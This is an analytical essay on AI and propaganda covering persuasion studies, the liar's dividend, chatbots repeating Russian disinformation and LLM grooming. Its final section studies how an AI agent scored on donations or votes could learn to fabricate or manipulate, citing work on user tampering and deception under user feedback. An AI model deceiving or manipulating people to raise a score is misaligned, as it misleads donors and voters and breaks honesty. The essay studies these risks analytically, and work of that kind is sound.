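The largest gap in the older evidence is conversation. Hackenburg and Margetts tested fixed messages, which cannot answer a reader's objections. The 2023 paper mentioned that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation, but set this aside in a footnote as "entirely speculative". By 2025, several experiments had shown that talking to a language model could change people's opinions, for instance by weakening their belief in false conspiracy theories. Simon and Altay accepted these results but noted that the participants were paid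 to take part, and that outside an experiment ordinary campaigning was still easier to scale up than chatbot conversations. They also suspected that models persuade mainly by supplying facts, which would make them less useful for promoting falsehoods, but conceded that a model can select true facts to support a dubious conclusion.

They compared closer relationships with AI to marriage to argue that such relationships would not change this. People tend to choose partners who already share their politics, and there is little evidence that partners then persuade each other to change their views. The comparison is suggestive, but an AI companion could be designed to win votes, which is not usually a spouse's aim.

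### The costs of alarm

Many sceptics believe that exaggerated warnings are themselves harmful. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, in which people were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. If people doubt true news more often than they believe false news, telling them to distrust what they read could make them doubt true news even more. Simon and Altay also worry that attention to AI distracts from more serious threats to elections, such as voter suppression and intimidation of election officials.

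In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) tested how warnings about disinformation affect people's political attitudes. In May 2022 they divided 1,790 Americans into three groups. One read an article that stressed the dangers of disinformation, another read a version that cited the same studies but added evidence of disinformation's limited reach, and a control group read nothing. All three groups then answered questions on seven-point scales.

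Compared with the control group, readers of the alarming article rated the threat 0.17 points higher, while readers of the balanced one rated it 0.81 points lower. Readers of the alarming article were also 0.19 points less satisfied with American democracy and 0.19 points more supportive of restricting online speech. The balanced article had no significant effect on either attitude. Neither article changed people's willingness to accept election results, their support for open debate or their support for democracy as a system.

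The effects are small, and the margin of error for each of the two 0.19-point changes nearly includes zero. The researchers tested several outcomes, which raises the risk that one reached significance by chance. Whether more support for speech restrictions counts as harm depends on one's opinion of the restrictions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effects to accumulate as people repeatedly encounter such warnings, but did not test this.

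Later research casts doubt on whether a more balanced tone solves the problem. Northwestern University's *New research shows perceptions of online misinformation may undermine satisfaction with democracy* describes an experiment from the 2022 midterm period. Messages about misinformation lowered satisfaction with democracy whether they presented misinformation as influential or as rare, so simply raising the subject may be enough to have this effect.

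The evidence on trust in true information is mixed. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite earlier studies in which warnings made people find both accurate and inaccurate information less credible. But in two experiments reported in Thorson's *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* (2024), news coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media and raised trust in print news. That would be an improvement for readers who move from unreliable posts to a newspaper.

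Warnings specifically about AI can do harm without much benefit. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. Warning people beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. Correcting the article afterwards did. This suggests that specific corrections are more worthwhile than general warnings, at least when someone can identify the false claim.

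Sceptics who think single messages rarely change minds should apply the same standard to alarming articles, as Simon and Altay do. They expect alarm to affect trust much less than the structural causes of its long decline do. They also accept that warnings about AI may have helped keep its effects small, and that overreacting may on average do less harm than underreacting.

The sceptical view also has a political use. In November 2026, after the US midterm elections, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that AI disinformation had once again failed to disrupt an election and credited discerning voters. Its comment gave no measurements of how much AI content circulated or its effect, so it is better evidence of what sceptics now believe than of what happened. Cato wants markets, platforms and civil society to deal with the problem through tools such as optional AI labels and notes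 that add context to posts, and it opposes making government an "arbiter of truth". Cato's *Misleading Panic over Misinformation* likewise recommends free expression as the best answer to bad speech.

People who consider the danger small can still support measures against it. Simon, Altay and Mercier explicitly left room for regulation, and they favoured stronger journalism, better media education and technical standards for showing where an image or recording came from.

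## The view that the main damage is to trust and to shared sources

AI propaganda could do serious damage even if, as sceptics argue, fakes rarely change votes. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, took this position after the US midterm elections of November 2026, which passed without major disruption. In CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026), he said the bigger threat was a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results cannot measure.

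Opinion surveys can miss this kind of damage too. Suppose a genuine recording shows a minister taking a bribe, and half the public decides it might be AI-generated. The minister's supporters keep supporting him, so his vote and approval rating don't change, but the country has lost a way to hold him to account. This view is mainly concerned with whether people who disagree about politics still accept the same recordings, news reports and reference works as evidence.

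AI could weaken this common ground in two ways. Real evidence may become less convincing because people know it could be fake. And the tools people use to check claims, which now include chatbots, may repeat false claims instead of correcting them.

### The liar's dividend

The *liar's dividend* is the benefit a person gets from calling real evidence fake once people know that fakes are common. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term in their work on deepfakes. The liar needs only an audience that has heard enough about fakes to find his denial plausible. He can benefit without making a fake or using AI, and honest warnings about deepfakes could also help him.

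*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, that tested whether such denials work. Participants read a report or watched a video about real misconduct by politicians, then read a response that the researchers had made up. Some responses falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. One version of this dismissal suggested that it is hard to know what is true any more, while another blamed the politician's opponents in order to rally supporters.

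Both kinds of false denial increased support for the politician, and they helped more than apologising or staying silent. They worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. They did not lower people's general trust in the media.

These results support the idea of a liar's dividend, but they are weaker evidence that AI is responsible for it. Politicians could dismiss a written report as fake news long before anyone could generate a convincing video. AI should make the most difference to denials of video, where the researchers found little effect. However, the experiments predate today's video generators. Viewers who know that anyone can make a realistic video in minutes may now be more willing to accept a denial, but only new experiments could show whether they are.

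The finding about media trust does not fit well with the broader claim that fakes reduce trust in general. But a survey experiment measures the effect of reading one denial, and Ahmed is worried about the effect of years of them. He has studied deepfakes in several countries, including the United States, and told CNA that fakes allow people to dismiss real evidence as made up, which adds to doubt about everything else they see online. His explanation is plausible, but it does not establish how large the effect is.

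Voters now have more reason to suspect a video. Spending on AI-generated political advertisements in the US rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million in the 2026 midterms, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. Most of the nearly 300 advertisements it identified came from the Republican side. One showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a US Senate seat in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. In another, viewed millions of times, he appeared to sing in a dress, as Tuquero (2026) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Many of these advertisements were too absurd to fool anyone, but a voter who sees enough of them learns that a video of a candidate may show something that never happened.

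In October, Talarico's spokesperson blamed "AI deepfakes, foreign bots, and conspiracy theories" for a much more serious allegation. The spokesperson was right about the deepfake, but a politician caught in a genuine video could say the same thing. To tell the two cases apart, voters need a source that can check the facts quickly, and some now ask a chatbot.

### The Talarico video

Early voting in Texas began on 19 October 2026. The next day, an X account posted a video in which a man said that Talarico had sexually assaulted him at a San Antonio middle school in 2012. The allegation was false, but whoever made the video built it around facts that a suspicious viewer could confirm. Talarico taught at that school from 2011 to 2013, and the account used the name of a real former pupil, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*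 (2026).

The account was about a month old. International Business Times UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026), which collects figures from several news outlets, reports that three large verified accounts reposted the video about twelve hours after it appeared. The video drew more than 850,000 views in its first 24 hours, and one post drew more than 1.3 million. One person can account for several views, and these figures do not measure how many viewers believed the video. X suspended the account, but copies were still circulating a week later.

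The three accounts had previously spread material from Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. The research firms Graphika and Alethea connected the new video to the group, as did Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University. In an Associated Press story republished as NDTV's *Russia-Linked AI Videos Target Midterms Candidates, Spread Disinformation*, Linvill said that accounts sharing the latest videos had also shared the group's earlier ones. In 2024, Storm-1516 spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. This evidence is circumstantial, but several teams reached the same conclusion. The Russian Embassy did not respond to the Associated Press and has previously denied interfering in US elections.

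On the morning of 21 October, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center, reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, also repeated it, citing pages that did not mention the matter.

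That same day, Lead Stories reached the real former pupil by phone. He said that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him. An online detection tool rated the two clips in the post as more than 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated. Lead Stories also searched Google News and Yahoo News for the allegation and found no reports from established outlets.

This lack of coverage is an example of a data void. Researchers first used the term for search engines, but it also applies to chatbots that search the web and write their answers from what they find. The accusation was too new to be in any model's training data, so the chatbots almost certainly found it online, where hardly anything contradicted it. Responsible editors do not report unverified accusations of sexual abuse, and their caution helps the void persist.

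Brandt concludes that AI has become a way to distribute propaganda as well as make it. Russian operations have long tried to borrow the credibility of others. They placed articles on independent news sites under a false name in 2016, recruited unwitting freelance journalists in 2020 and paid American influencers in 2024. A chatbot could serve the same purpose, because users may take its answers more seriously than a stranger's post.

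She also claims that chatbots help such content reach a much broader audience than a meme could, but this goes beyond the evidence. NewsGuard tested how the chatbots would answer but did not measure how many voters asked. Many of those who did ask had presumably already heard the accusation. Nimmo's Breakout Scale does not help here, because outsiders cannot watch a message spread through private chatbot conversations.

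Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from chatbots by accident, and does not claim that it was targeting them. Mother Jones' *Putin is meddling in the midterms to help Trump* (2026) judged that the false claims against Democrats had been "nipped in the bud", and Talarico later won the seat.

### The Pravda network

The dispute over the Pravda network is about whether propagandists can produce such answers on purpose. According to the Italian news site Decode39, the network consists of nearly 300 websites that pose as legitimate news outlets and republish pro-Kremlin material. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that the network had "infected" Western AI tools with Russian propaganda, and argued that the sites were meant to influence chatbots more than human readers. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios'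 *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for publishing large amounts of false material so that AI companies will collect it as training data, or so that chatbots will find it when they search the web. A false claim that a chatbot finds through search can drop out of its answers once better pages are available, but one learned in training can last until the company corrects or replaces the model. The chatbot may also repeat a claim learned in training without citing a source that would make a reader suspicious.

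NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network and found that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. One of its questions, quoted by The Daily Declaration (2025), was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Six of the ten repeated the false claim that Ukraine's president had banned the platform.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate, with only 21 of 416 answers (5 per cent) supporting a false claim. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known claims that major media had debunked, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, with details that no reputable outlet had covered.

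The result of a later test fell between the two. In July 2026 NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots on 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran. They asked about each claim once neutrally and once as if it were true (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted the rest as failures, including "muddled" answers that were partly correct.

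| Audit | Chatbots | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | Based on 15 claims spread by the Pravda network | Repeated false claims about 33% of the time |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 prompts, ranging from widely debunked to obscure claims | Supported a false claim in 5% of answers |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 | 30 questions on 15 claims spread by Russia, China and Iran | Failed to debunk the claim about 25% of the time |

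The wording of the questions explains part of the gap. Asking why Zelensky banned a platform assumes that he did, and encourages the chatbot to give a reason. NewsGuard also used prompts from an imaginary "malign actor" who wanted help with disinformation, in this audit and in an earlier one of a different Russian network. Such tests show how chatbots respond to leading or malicious prompts, but they are a poor guide to what ordinary users see. Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts for the Pravda audit.

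The wording cannot be the whole explanation, however. Each of Alyukov's prompts produced 32 answers, so the five taken from NewsGuard produced 160. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those five, the rate would have been only 13 per cent. NewsGuard tested more chatbots and may have used harder prompts that the researchers did not borrow. Alyukov and colleagues also say that NewsGuard counted answers that mentioned a false claim in order to flag it as disinformation. If so, its rate was too high. The researchers' own rate is also uncertain, because all 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, and a different 13 might have given a quite different result.

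Alyukov and colleagues found that the 34 answers with links to Pravda sites came almost entirely from narrow questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They reasoned that successful grooming would have produced links in answers to all kinds of questions, and concluded that the chatbots were relying on Pravda sites because they could find little else on these topics. Most of the 34 answers did not endorse the false claim, but about a third of that majority treated the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

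This is good evidence that data voids explain the links, but weaker evidence that they explain the false answers. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support. Copilot gave almost all the links, while Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers. A model that had learned a claim in training could repeat it without a link, so counting links cannot rule out that kind of grooming. The researchers doubt that the chatbots invented their false answers, since several chatbots made the same mistakes. But shared training material could explain those mistakes just as well as a data void could.

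They accept that a propagandist could target data voids deliberately. They doubt that the Pravda network does, because its sites translate pro-Kremlin articles in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. A network that republishes almost everything will still fill many voids without targeting them. Decode39 gives a later example from a NewsGuard audit of Anthropic's Claude. Eleven Pravda sites had spread a claim that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying every month while crossing a border river to avoid the draft, and Claude repeated it. Ukrainian officials put the total at 70 deaths on all the country's borders in four years.

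Both sides blame a shortage of reliable sources, as NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, does in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. They disagree mostly about whether Russia creates the problem on purpose and how often ordinary users encounter it. Intent affects the remedy because news organisations can fill a void by publishing facts, but only AI companies can remove planted material from training data.

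There is better evidence that a government can shape what models learn when it controls most of what people publish in a language. A state that censors its own press has far more power to do this than three hundred websites competing with the rest of the internet. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The same pattern appeared in other countries with little media freedom.

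### Whether chatbots are worse than what they replace

A chatbot that sometimes repeats propaganda could still be better than a search engine. NPR compared the two by counting only cases where the false claim went completely unchallenged. For search engines, this meant every relevant link on the first page repeated the claim uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often. Chatbots can also find a correction in another language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, described one that used a Turkish article to debunk a conspiracy theory when no other correction existed.

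AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than chatbots and left false claims unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. Companies differed widely: Google's AI Overview debunked most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of those they covered. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. The objection has some merit, since the test used only 30 questions, chosen because they concerned propaganda. But useful context may come too late in an answer. Meta AI presented a fabricated report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as the work of a real magazine, with no sign of doubt until the sixth paragraph.

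Citations do not solve the problem if few people read the cited pages. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of these claims were not fabricated, but a reader who trusts a list of links would not know that the support was missing, as in the Talarico case.

Chatbots are also a less uniform source than a newspaper. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated the same prompt, pairs of Gemini's answers differed on whether they supported the false claim in about 17 per cent of cases, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for the other three chatbots. Two voters who asked Gemini the same question could therefore get conflicting answers, even if no propagandist had tailored the answers to them.

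### AI's share of the loss of trust

The most serious difficulty for this view is that trust has many causes and nobody has measured AI's share. Simon and Altay attribute the long decline in trust mainly to structural causes, and it began well before ChatGPT. People can also mislead the public without AI. Earlier in the Texas race, two right-wing influencers posted a 45-second clip of a phone call as proof that Talarico had been a patient at a mental health centre in Ohio. The full recording lasted six minutes, and in it the centre's employee repeatedly said that she had no record of him, according to *Right-Wing Smear Campaign Against James Talarico Collapses in Mere Hours*, an article in the progressive news outlet Common Dreams. A voter who lost faith in online news that autumn might have done so because of the clip, the deepfake or neither, and researchers could not tell which from a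 survey about trust.

Like the claim about undetected swarms, this one risks being impossible to disprove. If people treat a disrupted election as evidence that AI is harmful, and a calm one as evidence only that the harm is too slow to see, no election could count against the claim. Also, a loss of trust in anonymous videos does no harm unless people stop believing genuine recordings or careful reporting too.

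Defenders of the view can reply that they are comparing AI's harms with one another, not comparing AI with other causes of distrust. AI might cause only a small part of the decline in trust and still do more harm that way than by changing votes. They can also test each mechanism without measuring trust across a country. Experiments can measure how much a false denial helps a politician, and audits can compare a chatbot's answers before and after a correction appears. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when reliable sources are scarce. He and other researchers found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

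As this reply shows, the theory can be tested, and some of the results so far count against its stronger versions. False denials did not reduce general trust in the media, and chatbots did better than search engines on foreign propaganda. The case for the theory is strongest for short periods when a new accusation is spreading and nobody has yet checked it. Estimating the harm in those periods would require records of what people asked and what answers they got. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to release such data in aggregate. Google and Microsoft could find out how many people asked about Talarico on 21 October, but neither responded to NewsGuard's requests for comment.

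## The view that an AI system could become the propagandist itself

The first three views mostly assume that some person wants to mislead the public, even if AI agents do the work. The fourth view drops this assumption. A charity or political campaign could tell an AI agent to raise as much money as possible, and the agent could start sending donors false stories because those stories bring in more. Nobody would have ordered the propaganda, and the organisation might not know about it.

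An AI system having "a goal of its own" can mean that it pursues an aim nobody gave it, or that it chooses deception as a step towards an aim people set. The argument in this section needs only the second, weaker meaning. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) study cases like this, in which a system manipulates people although its designers never intended it to. They conclude that nobody can yet rule this out, partly because researchers have no agreed definition of manipulation and no reliable way to measure it.

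### From a score to a false message

The argument begins with a social-impact objective, a goal measured by how people react, such as donations, votes, sign-ups or changed opinions. It has five steps:

1. An organisation scores an AI system on how people react to its messages.
2. To raise its score, the system has to learn which messages move people.
3. It learns by sending messages and observing the reactions.
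4. The score does not distinguish true messages from false ones. A donation counts the same whether a real story or a made-up one prompted it.
5. The system can therefore try a false message as a test and keep it if it works.

The fifth step depends on where the false message comes from. Older advertising software chose among messages that people had written, so a person had to supply the lie. A language model writes its own messages, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the text it learned from includes plenty of manipulation. A false message could also start as a mistake. If a model overstates the number of families a flood has made homeless, and the wrong number brings in more donations, the system could keep using it without ever having planned to lie.

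The argument also depends on some false message outperforming the best true one, which isn't guaranteed. If a true message raises more money, the same process will select it. But a writer who can make up facts has more stories to choose from than one who can't, so it would be surprising if a falsehood never did better with any audience.

Human campaigners face a similar temptation. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, a study of more than 300,000 emails from the 2020 US election cycle, found that some degree of deception or clickbait was normal among the roughly 3,000 campaigns and organisations that sent them. This suggests that organisations with names and reputations will mislead people to get an email opened, though it does not establish that testing led them to these tactics.

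### Exploration and exploitation

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Nobody gives it the right answers in advance, so what it learns depends on what it has tried. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta's staff used this method to train AdLlama, a model that writes advertisements.

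The simplest version of the problem is the "multi-armed bandit", named after a gambler facing several slot machines that look identical but pay out at different rates. One example in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) is a news website that picks a headline for each new visitor and observes whether the visitor clicks. The program has to balance *exploitation*, which means staying with the option that has done best so far, against *exploration*, which means trying others that might do better later. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) lists advertisement placement among the modern uses of this research.

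Exploitation alone does not work, because a program that always shows the current leader may never return to a good headline that happened to get no clicks from its first ten visitors. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) analyses two remedies. The program can show the leader most of the time and pick at random otherwise. Or it can follow "optimism in the face of uncertainty" and rank each option by how good it could plausibly be, given the results so far. An option with few trials could still turn out to be very good, so the program keeps trying it until the results make that unlikely.

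Either kind of program treats a false message like any other option with an unknown payoff. The optimistic program has a particular reason to try one, because it has no results yet that count against false messages.

Exploration loses some reward compared with choosing the best option from the start, and researchers call this loss *regret*. With *A* options and *T* trials, the best possible methods keep regret on the order of √(*AT*), so the average loss per trial is on the order of √(*A*/*T*). A campaign that sends 100 times as many messages therefore loses about a tenth as much per message while it learns. Large campaigns can test more messages, including false ones, for the same average loss.

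Persuasion is usually harder to learn than picking headlines. *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of an AI textbook, notes that rewards in reinforcement learning may be delayed. If someone donates a month after receiving the first of six emails, it is unclear which email prompted the donation. An AI agent can also face the trade-off between trying new messages and reusing those that worked, even without running a reinforcement learning algorithm or retraining its model. It could send two versions of an appeal and use the results to write the next batch.

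### An invented example

The figures in this example are made up. A charity's agent tests four appeals, three truthful and one about a child who does not exist. A "conversion" is a donation.

| Appeal | Conversion rate | Expected donations from 1,000 people | Expected donations from 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful A | 2.0% | 20 | 100 |
| Truthful B | 2.2% | 22 | 110 |
| Truthful C | 2.4% | 24 | 120 |
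| Fabricated | 3.6% | 36 | 180 |

The fabricated appeal beats the best truthful one by 1.2 percentage points. Whether the agent can be confident in that gap depends on the standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance if the agent repeated the test. For two appeals with conversion rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each sent to *n* people, the formula is:

*standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]*

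With 1,000 people per appeal, the standard error is about 0.76 percentage points, so the gap is about 1.6 standard errors. Two equally good appeals would show a gap at least that large in more than one test in ten. With 5,000 people per appeal, the standard error falls to 0.34 points and the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 2,000 tests.

An agent does not need to wait for that much certainty. Even with 1,000 people per appeal, the fabricated appeal would do better than the best truthful one about 94 per cent of the time, and a program that favours whichever appeal is ahead would start to favour it. By then 1,000 people would already have received a false story, and some would have donated because of it.

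Suppose the charity's mailing list has a million people and the agent uses 20,000 of them for the larger test. Sending the fabricated appeal to the other 980,000 would bring in about 11,760 more donations than sending the best truthful one.

The charity would lose something if anyone exposed the lie. Suppose this happens 5 per cent of the time. The lie gains 0.012 conversions per message sent, so the expected penalty cancels the gain only if:

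*0.05 × penalty when caught > 0.012*

The penalty for being caught must therefore exceed 0.24 conversions for every message sent. In a campaign of 100,000 messages, the lie brings in 1,200 extra donations, and the penalty would have to exceed 24,000 donations, although the fabricated appeal raises only 3,600 in total. If the only penalty were refunding every donor, the chance of being caught would have to exceed one in three before the truthful appeal did better. At a 5 per cent chance, deterring the lie requires a larger loss, such as years of lost donations or a fine, and that loss has to count in the agent's score.

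### Error, indifference, deception and testing

A false message from an AI system does not by itself show that the argument is correct. It could be a mistake, a sign that the system does not take truth into account, a lie or an experiment, and each would leave different evidence.

| Type of falsehood | What the system does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Makes a false claim by mistake | Its mistakes lower the score about as often as they raise it, and it drops them when given the correct facts |
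| Indifference to truth | Uses whatever works without checking it | False claims become more common where they pay and rarer when the scoring changes; available fact-checking tools go unused |
| Deliberate deception | Tries to make people believe something that it treats as false elsewhere | It gives the correct answer in another setting, or its planning notes contain the correct facts before it writes the claim |
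| Fabrication to measure a response | Makes something up to find out how people react | It sends the claim to one group and a comparison message to another, and its next step depends on the results |

A single campaign could move from error to indifference to deception. Suppose an AI system raising money after a flood uses an exaggerated figure by mistake, then keeps using it because it brings in donations, regardless of whether it is true. If someone then supplies the correct figure and the system goes on using the false one in order to mislead donors, it is deceiving them.

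Deception is the hardest to establish. Carroll and colleagues describe a broad consensus that it requires intending to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. They treat software as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. One proposed test for intent is whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. Foresight is hard to check because a language model's picture of the world cannot be inspected directly. Written plans help, but they may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

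Indifference is easier to test because it requires only a pattern. Investigators could change what the score rewards and see whether the falsehoods change too. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly uses intent to distinguish a systematic pattern that brings about an outcome from manipulation that happens by chance.

It is hard to classify an AI system's experiments as accidental or intentional. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that does something covert and harmful only while exploring, and argue that this seems accidental because the system does not do it consistently. That is reasonable for a program that picks messages at random. It is less convincing for an agent that writes a false claim to see what happens, since the agent planned the test even if it never uses the claim again. One way to tell whether an agent makes a false claim only to gather information or to achieve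 something else, such as raising money, is to stop it from seeing the results, because the claim would then serve a purpose only in the second case.

Definitions of manipulation do not always cover these cases. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person towards an objective hidden from them. Donors know that a charity wants their money, so an invented child in a fundraising email might not count as manipulation. It would still clearly be deceptive if the system intended donors to believe the story. An AI persona that posed as a neighbour and never mentioned the campaign behind it would be a much clearer case of manipulation.

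### Systems that change their users

The theory behind this view is older than today's AI agents and comes largely from research on recommender systems, the software that selects posts, videos or articles for each user. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Designers often specify a goal without specifying how the system should reach it. Changing users is an example of an "auto-induced distributional shift", which is any change that an algorithm causes in its own future data, such as a change in who uses the service or what they like.

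In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a system that would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and otherwise *hidden*. The system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. A social-impact objective may create an incentive to lie, but this alone does not show that any given system will lie.

Krueger and colleagues tested how easily a hidden incentive could be revealed. In one test, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round but lost a full point in the next. The researchers set the program to maximize only its current-round reward, so it should have defected, and with ordinary training it did. They then kept the reward the same but added an outer process that trained many copies at once and repeatedly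 replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Many of the programs now cooperated, giving up points in the current round for a larger gain in the next.

The outer process had a similar effect in a simulated news recommender. It made predictions more accurate, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60 per cent, so testing weaker systems would not have revealed it. The researchers tried to prevent the effect by rotating programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender simulation. By analogy, a company that runs many fundraising agents and keeps copying the most successful could select for manipulation even if each agent considers only its next message.

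In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) applied this concern to political opinion. "User tampering" means that a recommender changes people's opinions to get more engagement from them later. Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish a system that could learn to do this from one that exploits tampering. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different choice from the one it would have learned if recommendations could not change people's preferences.

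In their simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earned a reward for every click and could not observe users' opinions directly. The researchers programmed users to become more partisan when shown articles from the opposing side, an effect loosely based on studies of social media. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not try to polarise centrist users, since that would not have increased clicks.

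The recommender also used the strategy on simulated users who were not in its training. A simple alternative that was not designed to polarise users earned similar rewards, yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarising strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their environment was highly abstract. Because they built the polarising effect into the program, the result shows that an algorithm can find and use such an effect, but not that real recommenders do.

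Two papers led by Micah Carroll explain why an ordinary score would reward this. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, note that engagement measures place no value on how people's preferences change. A system could completely overwrite a person's tastes and still score well if that person kept clicking. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into mathematical form. Many recommenders in effect maximise the following total:

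*total score = the sum, over all steps, of the reward at each step as judged by the person's preferences at that step*

The researchers give the example of a user called Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one the system shows him scores −100 because he dislikes it, but it also turns him into a believer, so each later one scores +100. The total becomes positive at the third step, so converting him is the best strategy over any period longer than two steps. For a simple class of models in which a person can change once and never change back, the researchers prove more generally that if influence raises the average reward in the long run, it becomes the best strategy over a long enough period.

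This gives propaganda a more lasting benefit than one donation, because a false story could turn a reader into someone who responds to similar stories for years. But these recommenders only choose which existing items to show, and none of them made up facts. The theory explains why a system might gain by changing people, but it explains fabrication only if we also assume that a language model will write a falsehood and keep it.

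### Honesty training, exposure and simulated people

Developers train models to be truthful, and an operator can tell an agent to send only accurate messages. The score is then only one influence on the agent's behaviour, and the agent may never act on an incentive to lie. A model trained to refuse to invent facts, for example, might never write the fabricated appeal. This is a serious objection to the argument, which describes a system that only maximises its score.

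Making a model mostly truthful may not be enough, however, because selecting its most effective messages can raise the share of false ones. Suppose a model writes 1,000 appeals, of which ten contain fabrications. If the system keeps only the twenty best performers and all ten false appeals are among them, the share of false appeals rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. Instructions can also fail. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) report that models competing for simulated audiences produced more disinformation even when told to stay truthful.

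Honesty training often relies on human ratings, which have weaknesses. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest that models may sound authoritative when they are wrong because that tone persuades raters. Williams and Carroll (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that models could learn to manipulate only the most vulnerable simulated users, which would make the problem easy to miss. A ban on false statements would also allow misleading true ones. For example, someone could try to keep a friend from flying by talking about real recent crashes.

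Reliably checking every message before anyone receives it would do more. If the system could earn nothing from unsupported claims, the fourth step of the argument would fail. But many persuasive claims are hard to verify. A checker could look up how many people a flood has displaced, but it probably couldn't confirm the story of one unnamed family.

The objection that exposed lies hurt the liar is strongest for organisations that depend on repeat donors or voters. Their losses could easily exceed the 0.24 conversions per message in the example. The operator of a network of disposable accounts has much less to lose, because they can abandon an exposed persona and create another.

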